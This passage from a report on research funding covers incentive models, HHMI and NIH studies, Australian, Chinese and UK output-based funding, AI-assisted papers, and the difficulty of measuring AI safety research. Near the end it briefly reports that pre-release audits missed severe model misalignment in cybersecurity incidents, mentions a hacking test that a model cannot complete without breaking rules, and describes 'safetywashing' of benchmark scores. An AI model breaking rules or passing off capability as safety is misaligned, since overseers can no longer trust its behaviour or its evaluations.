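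Suppose a biologist's usual experiments succeed half the time. She also has a new idea with an even chance of being right. If it is right, experiments based on it succeed 80 per cent of the time, and if it is wrong, they never do. So *q* is 0.4, and *s* is 0.8 because a first success means the idea is right. Over two experiments, trying the idea first gives her an expected 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.30, or 1.02 successes, slightly more than the 1.00 she would expect from her usual experiments.

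If her funder stops paying her after an early failure, she loses the last term, the chance to recover. The new idea then yields 0.72 successes on average and safe work yields 0.75, so she chooses the safe work.

| Expected successes | Safe work | New idea |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, money continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Two periods, money stops after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
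| Seven periods, money continues after a failure | 3.50 | 4.12 |

Over seven periods, trying the idea first yields 18 per cent more than playing safe, because she has more time to use what she learns. Manso makes the same point about teams, where one person's discovery can help everyone.

Funders who tolerate failure still need to tie some money to results, since a researcher whose money never depends on them could do nothing. In Manso's model, the cheapest way to get someone to explore is to reward success in the second period, even if it follows a failure, and to pay nothing extra for an early success, because the safe method is more likely to produce one. Somebody who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than somebody who succeeds and then fails.

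The funder also has to commit in advance. Manso finds that when the aim is exploration, a series of short contracts always costs more than one long contract, and sometimes cannot bring about exploration however much the funder pays. If the first contract rewards success, people use the safe method, and if it rewards failure, they shirk. A seven-year term is one way to make the commitment believable.

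A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso supports the theory. Participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand and could experiment with its location. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80 per cent of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended in the best location, compared with 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those paid by performance throughout. Removing the penalty for failure helped, and rewarding later success helped further. But the game was much shorter than a research career, and scientists care about much more than pay.

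### What happened to the scientists HHMI chose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested the idea on real careers. They compared 73 HHMI Investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who relied on NIH grants and had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They chose prizewinners because HHMI picks from the very top of the profession, which would have made a comparison with ordinary NIH grantees unfair.

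They then estimated, from each scientist's career up to that point, how likely HHMI was to appoint her, and gave more weight to prize winners who closely resembled the appointees. Finally, they compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

The appointments raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Investigators also published 35 per cent more "flops", papers that drew fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. They also moved further from the topics of their earlier work than the prize winners did.

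The main doubt is whether HHMI caused any of this, because its panels may have picked people who were about to do their best work and would have written the same papers with NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues give two replies. First, the two weighted groups were on similar paths before the appointments. Second, a scientist who was simply getting better should have had fewer flops, while one who was taking more risks should have had more flops as well as more successes.

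The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an Investigator who publishes 39 per cent more papers will publish about 39 per cent more flops even if she takes no more risks than before. The share of Investigators' papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1 per cent rose by about two-fifths. These results fit greater productivity at least as well as greater risk-taking. The change of topics is better evidence that Investigators used their freedom.

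Even if HHMI investigators and the researchers they are compared with had similar publication records before the appointments, this doesn't prove that the funding caused later differences, because experts may see promise that has not yet appeared in print. A comparison with finalists who narrowly lost would be more convincing, but HHMI appoints so few people that it would take many years to gather enough finalists.

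Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from a package of more money, time, freedom and prestige. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, point out that it is hard to attribute the results to any one of these. A funder deciding between one Investigator and several ordinary grants would also need to know the output per dollar, and a 39 per cent rise in papers could be a poor return on $11 million.

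### How often to check

HHMI's renewals are staged funding with unusually long stages. The review of past work, which Carnehl and colleagues call "retrospective evaluation", gives researchers a reason to work. But their simple model of staging, described at the start, assumes that the funder can tell at every review who did the work. If the funder sees only results, the timing of the review matters a great deal.

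Suppose, as a made-up example, that safe work has a 50 per cent chance of a visible result each year and exploratory work has a 15 per cent chance. The funder stops supporting anyone who has no visible result by the review.

| Years before the review | Safe researchers with nothing to show | Exploratory researchers with nothing to show | Years of money for someone who does no work |
|---|---|---|---|
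| 3 | 13% | 61% | 3 |
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 5 |
| 7 | 1% | 32% | 7 |

A review after three years would remove most of the people doing exploratory work, however hard they had tried, and anyone who foresaw this would choose safe work. A review after seven years would remove half as many, but a recipient who had stopped working would keep the money four years longer. HHMI can take that risk partly because it selects recipients so carefully at the start. A scientist with decades of good work is less likely to stop than someone the funder knows nothing about.

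Pressure for quick results can also lower the quality of finished work. Carnehl and colleagues cite a study of structural biology by Hill and Stein (2024), in which projects that promised more recognition were completed faster and were of lower quality. Those scientists were hurrying to beat rivals, but a review date could plausibly have the same effect.

### Risk and renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether NIH penalizes risk when it decides on ordinary renewals. They studied 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45 per cent of which NIH renewed. They used the papers from each period to measure risk in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth after adjusting for the scientist's age, record, institution and other characteristics.

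| Measure of risk | How far renewal rates fell, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 |
| A paper that later research cited without citing its sources | 11.1 |
| Topics new to the scientist | 6.9 |
| Topics that similar grant holders were not studying | 4.0 |

Scientists faced about the same penalty for changing topic even when they had proposed the change in their original application and NIH had agreed to fund it. The penalty for risk was generally larger for new investigators and seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Work on topics new to the whole literature did better than average, so reviewers do not seem to dislike novelty itself.

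Some penalty for risk may be reasonable, since a risky project can also be a bad one. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, because among the grants NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. But the risky grants that NIH declined to renew may have been worse.

They describe their results only as associations. They could not see renewal applications, so they count a scientist who never applied the same as one whom NIH turned down. Someone who has moved to a new topic may well prefer to seek a new grant for it, which would make the penalty for changing topic look larger than it was. NIH has the records to check this. In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggests using data on unsuccessful applications to see whether the penalty already exists when scientists first apply, and outlines four randomised trials of changes to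 peer review.

### What researchers say they would do

When HHMI lengthened its terms from five years to seven, it claimed the extra years would let researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham tested this claim in the national survey of professors described earlier. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of randomly chosen size and length would change her work.

Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. This fits Manso's argument, because a long grant does not protect an assistant professor whose university will review her for tenure in three years. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed. Larger grants also made them more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something less related to their current work. Neither length nor size affected how much they would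 do to make their results more reliable.

All these effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent longer or larger changed the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. On this evidence, HHMI's 40 per cent extension would have changed very few people's plans.

Professors did not value extra time much either. Myers and Tham describe the worth of a grant of amount *A* and length *D* as proportional to

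*A*^*γ* *D*^(1−*γ*),

and estimate *γ* at about 0.8. A professor with $600,000 over three years would then give up about $42,000 to spread the rest over four. The average professor in the survey would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what recipients do. This adds to the doubt about HHMI, whose results might come mostly from attracting and choosing unusual people. However, the survey asked about a single grant in addition to a professor's other funding, and someone who expects to win other grants can already plan beyond the end of this one. HHMI covers both an Investigator's salary and her laboratory, so keeping or losing its support could matter much more to her than the length of one grant among several. The professors were also predicting their own behavior, and they may not know what they would do with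 seven secure years, since grants longer than six years are exceptionally rare.

### When there is little record to go on

A funder can trust a record only if it is long enough to separate ability from luck. If results from any two years correlate at 0.2, the formula used earlier for averaging reviewers gives a two-year record a reliability of 0.33 and a seven-year record 0.64. HHMI's requirement of seven years as an independent scientist therefore removes a good deal of noise, but it also excludes everyone who is just starting.

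The institute funds those people through a separate programme, the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars. HHMI appoints scholars for five years and adds another five if a midpoint evaluation goes well. It has widened eligibility for 2026 to include some scientists who do not yet have a faculty post. UC Davis Health's notes list a research budget, apparently for this programme, of $500,000 a year for the first five years and $600,000 a year for the next five. If so, $3 million of the $5.5 million total depends on the evaluation. The institute commits less money to people it knows less about, as a microgrant funder might on a smaller scale.

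Staging brings back some of the pressure that long terms are meant to remove. With the invented figures above, 44 per cent of people doing exploratory work would have nothing to show after five years. Newcomers also have the most to lose from a bad review, and NIH seems to treat them the most harshly for taking risks.

At the first review, a funder could ask what the researcher tried, why it failed and what she would do next, instead of counting results. Reviewers would have to understand the work well enough to tell an honest failure from neglect, which takes more time than reading a list of papers. HHMI already allows a two-year phase-out for Investigators who ask to leave, with full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget. A similar phase-out would give a newcomer whose risky project failed time to find other support.

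Choosing whom to fund is harder still in new fields, where even senior people have no record. A chemist with twenty excellent years of work has shown that she can finish difficult projects, but much of her skill may not transfer to a new field. Her reviewers will also come from older fields and may not know what good progress looks like. A funder that waits for reliable records will miss the years when researchers have the fewest other sources of money, so to support them in those years it has to choose people mostly on their work elsewhere and its own judgement of their ideas.

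## Paying for measured output in Australia, China and the United Kingdom

HHMI has a panel read a scientist's work every several years. Reading is slow and expensive, and some governments and universities have preferred to pay by the number of papers. Nobody has to describe the discovery in advance, as they would for a prize, so one rule can cover every subject from geology to law. But paying by the count works only if the count is a good proxy for output and remains one after money depends on it.

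### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses how to pay someone who has several tasks when the payer can measure only some of them. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In Greenville, South Carolina, one teacher gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

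In their model, an incentive has two effects. It makes people work harder, and it also changes what they work on. Suppose a researcher spends *t*₁ hours a week on papers the funder can count and *t*₂ hours on checking her results, which the funder cannot see. The funder observes only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is luck, and pays her *αx* + *β*, a bonus on top of a salary. The arrangement is then worth

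*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

to the two of them together. *B* is the value of the research, *C* is what the hours cost her, *r* is how much she dislikes risk and *σ*² is the variance of luck. The salary *β* drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. The last term is the cost of making her income depend on luck, and doubling the bonus quadruples it.

The cost *C* depends only on her total hours, so an hour of writing is as tiring as an hour of checking. If she has no preference between them, even a tiny bonus for papers moves all her hours into writing them. If unchecked papers are worthless, the best bonus is zero, provided she will do a reasonable amount of work for a salary alone. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities that compete with it for time get harder to measure. They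 suggest this is why a publication may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

Most researchers care whether their results are right, so a bonus would probably shift only some of their hours to publishing. In an invented example, a researcher works forty hours a week. Without a bonus, she cares equally about publishing and being right, so she splits her time evenly. A moderate bonus makes publishing three times as important to her as checking, and a large one makes it nine times as important. The number of papers rises in proportion to the hours she spends on them, but her output is √(*t*₁*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are her hours of publishing and checking, so neither activity is worth anything without the other.

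| | Hours on papers | Hours on checking | Papers (no bonus = 100) | Output (no bonus = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate bonus | 30 | 10 | 150 | 87 |
| Large bonus | 36 | 4 | 180 | 60 |

A funder that looked only at the papers would think the large bonus a great success.

The bonus might also make her work longer. To match her original output, she would have to work 46 hours with the moderate bonus and 67 with the large one. A bonus could therefore help if researchers had been doing very little research, but would probably do harm if they were already working as much as they could.

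Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the two tasks to different people and offer strong incentives only to the person whose work is easy to measure. A laboratory could pay one team by the number of samples it sequences and pay a fixed salary to another that interprets the sequences. Writing a paper is harder to separate from checking it, because the person who ran the experiment often knows best where it might have gone wrong.

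### Australia's publication formula

*What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) describes one of the purest cases of paying universities by the number of their publications. Australia set aside about 5 per cent of its block grants to universities for research, and from the early 1990s it divided this money by formula. The formula at first rewarded only the outside money that universities raised, but in 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate students. The largest fund held A$218.6 million in 1996. The government allocated 12.5 per cent of it according to publications, so a university with 4 per cent of the country's publications got about A$1.1 million for them.

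Anyone could work out what a paper was worth to a university, and the figures soon became common knowledge.

| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Publications, weighted by type | Value of one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

A book counted as five articles, and an article in *Nature* earned the same amount as one in an obscure journal. The value of an article rose between 1996 and 2000, even though there was less money, because the number of eligible publication types fell from 22 to four after an audit.

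Total funding was also fixed, so if every university had published 50 per cent more, each would have received the same amount and the payment per article would have fallen by a third. As in a grant contest, much of the extra work would only have offset extra work by others.

Butler sorted scientific journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles, and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

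| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The timing alone proves little, so she looked for other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and none of them had a similar turning point. The pattern appeared in nearly every field, although it was weaker in physics. In chemistry, universities' share of the second quarter fell by 17 per cent while their shares of the bottom two quarters more than doubled.

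This is fairly good evidence that something specific to universities changed, but the formula was not the only possible cause. In 1988 Australia had turned its institutes of technology and teaching colleges into universities, and their staff were under new pressure to do research. It would also be a little surprising if a payment as small as A$761, made to the university and not to the author, changed what a chemist does, unless universities passed the incentive on through promotions and appointments.

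Some of the increase may also have come from researchers switching journals. Universities had to prove that an article was peer reviewed, but the auditors accepted any journal in the main citation index without question. A geologist who used to publish in an unindexed regional journal therefore had a reason to send the same work to an indexed one. Butler's data would then show an extra paper even though the geologist had written no more than before.

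### The dispute over quality

Some people suggested a more favourable reading of the same data to Butler at the time. Australian universities had also increased their share of papers in the best journals. Suppose they began with 100 papers in each quarter, and that papers in the four quarters draw 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations on average. If the paper counts then rise by Butler's percentages, total citations rise by 33 per cent while citations per paper fall by 11 per cent. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the country wanted more knowledge or a better average paper. Butler mainly objected that the government had designed the formula to reward quality, which publication counts do not measure.

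She had also reported that the citation impact of Australian papers had fallen relative to that of many other rich countries. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated her analysis with longer time series, extended it, and concluded that her main claims were wrong. By their account, Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its papers both rose after it introduced output-based funding, so its total impact grew a great deal.

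Butler replied in the same journal that they had misunderstood the Australian context. The disagreement is hard to settle because the result depends heavily on which years and institutions the analyst includes. A longer series gives slow effects time to appear, but it also covers later policies. In 2010, for example, Australia began a national assessment of research quality, which could have raised citations even if the publication formula had lowered them. A national average also includes hospitals and CSIRO, which the formula did not fund.

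After the dispute, Butler's first finding is better supported than her second. Australian universities did publish much more, and their papers shifted towards less-cited journals in the 1990s. It is much less certain that the formula made Australian research worse. The evidence is not strong enough to prove that counting papers ruins research, although people often cite the Australian case as proof.

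The formula was hard to abolish even after the government came to doubt it. In 1999 a ministerial paper said that the publications measure had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality" and proposed to drop it. Over half of universities received more than the standard tenth of their allocation through publications, and one received over 40 per cent. The vice-chancellors' committee argued for keeping the measure, and the government gave way. One university complained that collecting and verifying its publications cost more than they earned. By 2017 universities reported only their research income in the annual collection.

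### Paying more for better journals

A funder can try to improve on a plain count of papers by giving more weight to those in better journals. Since 1989 Spain has paid salary bonuses to researchers who publish in prestigious journals, mostly journals in about the top third of their field. Butler reports that the number of Spanish papers in international journals then rose well above its long-term trend. She regards this as a success because Spain wanted its researchers to publish more and to publish internationally. Other researchers have since questioned whether the bonuses caused the growth, because Spain was also hiring scientists and spending more on research.

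Norway built journal quality into the funding formula for its universities in the 2000s. An article in an ordinary scholarly journal earns one point, and one in a selected group of leading journals earns three. A chemist therefore earns her university the same amount by publishing three ordinary articles as by publishing one in a leading journal. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Australia and argued that Norway's system had worked better, because the number of papers rose without a drop in their impact. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) replies that the comparison's evidence does not support this conclusion.

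Chinese universities gave much larger rewards and paid them directly to authors. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examines the bonus policies of 100 universities, which offered from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. In 2016 the average bonus was $43,783 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* and $984 for one in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that aims to publish any sound study.

These bonuses made it worth submitting papers to journals that would probably reject them. Suppose a scientist cared only about the bonus and was sure of getting into *PLOS ONE*. Even if she could submit to only one journal, she would do better to choose *Nature* if her chance there was more than about 2.2 per cent. Since she could send the paper to *PLOS ONE* after a rejection, trying *Nature* first risked only some delay and made sense even with a much smaller chance.

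*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) examined a decade of submissions to *Science* from 30 countries, some of which had introduced rewards for publishing. Cash bonuses were associated with about 46 per cent more submissions but no matching rise in accepted papers. Career incentives, such as promotion, were more closely associated with increases in acceptances.

If submissions rise by 46 per cent and acceptances stay the same, the success rate falls by almost a third. The journal's editors and reviewers, many of them in other countries, do the extra work, not the university that pays the bonuses. However, acceptances are a severe test of the bonuses, because *Science* has room for only so many papers. Some rejected papers may have been better than what their authors would otherwise have written, and may have appeared in other good journals. The countries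 with bonuses may also have differed from the others in ways that affected submissions.

In February 2020 China's ministries of education and of science told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers in indexed journals. They also told universities to judge researchers on a few representative works instead of long publication lists, and to give more credit for papers in Chinese journals. The country's count of indexed papers kept growing afterwards. The bonuses may still have raised the count, because research spending was growing too and many of the later papers came from work begun before the reform.

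Banning cash bonuses does not remove the pressure to publish, because universities can also make jobs and promotions depend on publication targets. Zhang and Wang (2024) interviewed scientists at elite Chinese universities and reported that such targets still pushed some of them towards misconduct. A young lecturer who will lose her post without five papers has a stronger incentive to publish than one who may earn an extra $1,000 for each.

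### The Research Excellence Framework

The United Kingdom pays universities for past research too, but it asks experts to read the work. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) takes place every six to eight years. Each university submits selected papers, books and other work in each subject, along with case studies of the research's effects outside universities and a description of its research environment. Panels of academics grade these from one star to four. The results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year, which universities can spend largely as they wish.

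In England's funding formula, four-star work has counted four times as much as three-star work, and anything below three stars has earned nothing. The funding bodies also adjust for the number of researchers and the cost of the subject. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to lead Research England, the main English funding body, told MPs that the formula is very complex. He expects a simpler one by the time the next results come out, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*.

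In the 2021 exercise, 157 institutions submitted 185,594 pieces of work by 76,134 staff, or about 2.4 each. Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023) puts the cost of the previous exercise, in 2014, at £246 million. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* breaks down the £471 million. Universities spent £430 million preparing their submissions, the panels' time cost £24 million, and the funding bodies spent £17 million. The total is roughly £2,500 for each piece of work, or £6,000 for each researcher.

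UKRI estimates this cost at 3 to 4 per cent of the funding allocated using the results. By comparison, the evaluation of Horizon 2020 cited earlier estimated that grant writing alone cost 30 to 50 per cent of that programme's funding. The REF costs less relative to the funding because one exercise determines several years of funding for whole universities. More than nine-tenths of the REF's cost is what universities spend deciding what to submit and how to present it, so reading the work is only a small part.

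### Whether judging a few works is better than counting many

The REF removes the main fault of the Australian formula, because a researcher's twentieth minor paper earns her university nothing. But it still rewards quantity to some extent. Suppose a university will submit only each researcher's best paper since the last exercise. One researcher writes twelve quick papers, each with a 10 per cent chance of earning four stars. Another writes four careful ones, each with a 25 per cent chance. The first has a 72 per cent chance of at least one four-star paper, compared with 68 per cent for the second. Under the Australian formula, the first would have earned the university three times as much as the second.

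Panels also have an easier job than those that choose between grant proposals. They judge finished work, and their random mistakes partly cancel out because the money depends on a whole department's grades. A department of thirty people that submits an average of 2.4 works per person receives 72 grades, and the random error in their average is less than an eighth of the error in a single grade. But if panels tend to undervalue a kind of research, averaging doesn't correct that bias.

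Some evidence suggests bias against unusual work. McNay (1998), cited by the economist Alberto Baccini, found that the REF's predecessor hindered multidisciplinary research in management, even though that assessment relied entirely on peer review. A researcher who combines economics and biology may reasonably worry that neither panel will rate her paper highly.

*UK Research Assessment Exercises* (Moed, 2008) offers the best evidence that British researchers respond to how their work is assessed. Before the 1992 exercise, which asked for total publication counts, researchers published many more articles. Before the 1996 exercise, which put more weight on quality, they published more in highly cited journals. In the late 1990s universities increased the number of staff they could count as research-active, partly by getting people to write papers together, but joint publishing did not make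 staff more productive. The first two changes happened in the same country a few years apart, so national differences can't explain them. But other things also changed in those years, and Moed infers researchers' motives from the timing.

Assessment deadlines also affect what researchers publish. Groen-Xu and colleagues (2023) found that British researchers published more just before a deadline, and that these papers were cited less than those published just after it. A researcher with a promising result eight months before the deadline may publish what she has instead of running another year of experiments.

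The panels gave four stars to 30 per cent of what they assessed in 2014 and 41 per cent in 2021. British research may have improved, but universities have also become better at choosing what to submit, the rules on who and what to include changed, and panels may have become more generous. The REF is a poor test of whether the research budget is producing excellence, though Smith described it to MPs as an "inbuilt" one. The universities that want the money choose the evidence, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without the exercise.

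The next round is meant to put less pressure on individuals. The government paused preparations in September 2025. When they resumed, REF 2029, the team that runs the exercise, announced that published and other work would decide 55 per cent of a university's result, effects outside universities 25 per cent, and the research environment 20 per cent. It recommends that universities submit no more than five works by any one researcher, and it has dropped the minimum of one. A department of thirty that needs 72 works could take all of them from fifteen people. The other fifteen could then spend years on a difficult problem, but their university might decide that it did not need them.

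REF 2029 (2026) published the final rules in November 2026, and universities must submit by November 2028. Under the rules, panels should treat every form of research as equal, so a good dataset or piece of software should earn as much as a good article. This addresses part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem by letting universities get credit for work that a count of papers leaves out. Universities still get no credit for work that leaves nothing to submit, such as the three months a biologist spends finding the error in a colleague's analysis before publication.

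The environment score will use a different kind of proxy, mostly universities' written descriptions, because a pilot found only a few numbers that would compare research environments fairly without a large burden. Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* reports that panel members have debated how to audit these statements and what evidence universities should supply. A senior professor at a research-intensive university told the magazine that universities may be tempted to exaggerate, and that polishing the text with AI could make their statements indistinguishable. Simon Green, who sat on a panel in the pilot, thinks misrepresentation would be hard to prove unless it involved a technical breach. Describing its culture more favourably often costs a university much less than improving it.

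### Comparing countries

Few countries have relied on a mechanical count of output to allocate research funding. Butler cites a survey of 14 countries by Geuna and Martin (2003), in which only Australia and Finland used numerical measures of past performance to divide core research funding. Many more countries have since adopted some form of performance-based funding, which raises the question of whether their research has improved faster than that of other countries.

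In a comparison of national research systems, Sandström and Van den Besselaar found that differences in overall funding explain nearly 70 per cent of the variation in highly cited papers between countries. The other 30 per cent or so reflects everything else, including whether core funding depends on performance, how much money researchers have to compete for, and how much freedom they and their universities have. They also measured each country's efficiency by the percentage growth in its highly cited papers for each one per cent increase in funding. By this measure, a country that raised funding by 20 per cent and gained 24 per cent more such papers would be more efficient than one that raised it by 50 per cent and gained 40 per cent more.

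Comparing changes in this way avoids some of the problems caused by countries defining research spending differently in their statistics. Sandström and Van den Besselaar found that neither performance-based funding nor more competition for grants explained which countries were efficient. The efficient systems tended to combine generous core funding with thorough evaluation of finished research. This seems to favour something like the REF over the Australian formula, but they present their finding as a pattern in limited data and say that better data are needed.

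The label "performance-based" also covers very different schemes. Norway's universities earn points from a journal list, Britain's submit work to panels, and Finland has used both national indicators and a publication score for university hospitals. The share of funding involved varies too. A simple yes-or-no comparison would treat a country that allocates 2 per cent of its university funding by formula the same as one that allocates 60 per cent.

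Governments often introduce performance-based funding alongside other reforms, as Australia did when it created new universities, and they may do so because they worry that research is falling behind. If papers then improve, the formula may be credited with a recovery that more money or better hiring caused. Only a few dozen countries have good enough data, which makes it hard to separate four or five explanations that tend to occur together. Evidence from within one country, like Moed's, is easier to interpret because researchers there faced several sets of rules in turn.

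### Papers written with AI

All of these schemes rested on the assumption that a paper takes a fair amount of human work. Language models have made this less true. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", whose use suddenly rose far above earlier trends. They estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of language models.

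AI help with wording seems to increase the number of papers researchers write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) compared researchers who had apparently adopted these models with others who had not. Adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint site for physics and computer science, and over 50% more on sites for biology and social science. Polished, complex writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but in papers written with AI it went with a worse one.

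Researchers who adopted AI may have been about to publish more anyway. Some of the extra papers may also report good research that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which is especially plausible for researchers whose first language is not English, who seem to have gained the most. But even if all the extra papers are sound, the increase makes a paper count harder to interpret. Suppose one chemist publishes ten papers without AI, while another uses it to publish nearly eleven, a third more than the eight she would have published otherwise. The second chemist would receive more under a formula that counts papers, although AI may have changed only how fast she writes.

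Paying for each paper could also mean that papers are checked less carefully. If AI halves the time it takes to write a paper and the researcher in the forty-hour example still spends twenty hours on writing and twenty on checking, she produces twice as many papers and each gets half the checking. Without a bonus, she might use the time saved to check more, but a payment for each paper gives her a reason to write more papers instead.

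Suchak and colleagues (2025) describe what may be an extreme case in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*. They counted papers that used a large public American health survey to link one factor, such as a vitamin, with one disease. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Of 28 such papers about depression, only 13 had findings that remained statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of links researchers could have tested. They did not show that AI had written the papers, but the data are free and each paper follows the same template, so software makes this sort of work very easy.

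Similarly, among the NIH grants described earlier, Qian and colleagues linked heavy use of AI in proposals to slightly more papers but no clear increase in highly cited ones.

AI also makes comparisons over time unreliable, because it changes the relation between the proxy and output. A university that published 20 per cent more papers in 2026 than in 2022 may have done better research, hired more people or bought better software. Counting citations only partly solves this, because more papers contain more references, which may raise the citation counts of older work.

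The REF should be less exposed, because a university gains nothing from a paper that it does not submit. But the panels still have to read what it does submit, and they may be tempted to use AI for that too. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England said the exercise was "not the place to experiment" with AI tools when so much money is at stake. She added that even the exercise after 2029 would not adopt anything radically different until the funders had tested it.

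### When payment raises real output

Paying researchers for something the funder can count is most likely to increase output when they have been doing little of it and it is useful in itself. Spain wanted its scientists to publish in international journals, and it is hard to get a paper into a good one without doing some decent research. Similarly, a modest bonus may persuade members of a department with years of finished but unpublished experiments to write them up, so that other researchers can use the results. Once they have cleared the backlog, a larger bonus mostly gives them a reason to split each new finding into more papers.

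The risk is greatest where researchers already work long hours and have an easier way to raise their measured output than doing better research. Australian universities could raise their publication counts with papers in journals that few people read, and AI has since made this easier in every country. Weighting papers by journal makes it harder, but leaves much of the funding decision to editors who do not know what the funder wants. China's experience suggests that large rewards can also flood those editors with weak submissions.

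In the forty-hour example, the moderate bonus reduced output by 13 per cent and the large one reduced it by 40 per cent. A funder that is unsure how good its measure is should therefore attach little money to it, or use it only to identify people who have stopped working altogether.

A funder can also check whether its payments are working by measuring something it does not pay for. Australia counted nearly 27,000 weighted publications for its 2002 payments. It could have drawn a random 1 per cent of each year's publications, asked specialists to check the analysis, and kept the results out of the formula so that researchers had no financial reason to write for the checkers. If the number of papers had risen by half and the share that passed had stayed the same, Australia would have had some reason to think it was getting more sound research. If the share had fallen by a third, it would have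 been paying for more papers but getting no more sound ones.

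## Whether output can be measured in AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. A funder would therefore like to know how much each grant lowers the chance of that harm, but nobody can observe that chance directly. Suppose a research programme cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent. To detect this as reliably as a typical medical trial detects a drug's effect, the funder would have to compare about 13,500 worlds with the programme to 13,500 without it. The funder can observe only one world, which will probably avoid the catastrophe with or without the programme.

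Smaller failures do happen, and developers test their models for them before release, but the tests can miss serious ones. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot complete without breaking the rules.

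### Papers and benchmark scores

As in other fields, AI has made paper counts less informative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents write a short paper about each method to be tested. The agents produced 1,601 papers, each with at least five references, so posting them online would have added more than 8,000 citations. Many of the papers were close variations on one idea. For example, 98 per cent of those on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, used the same basic approach.

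Funders might look instead at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, standardised the scores on each test, and combined them into one capability score per model. They weighted the tests to best capture the differences between models (the first principal component), and the resulting score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

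| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |

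The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top three safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability tests. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however.

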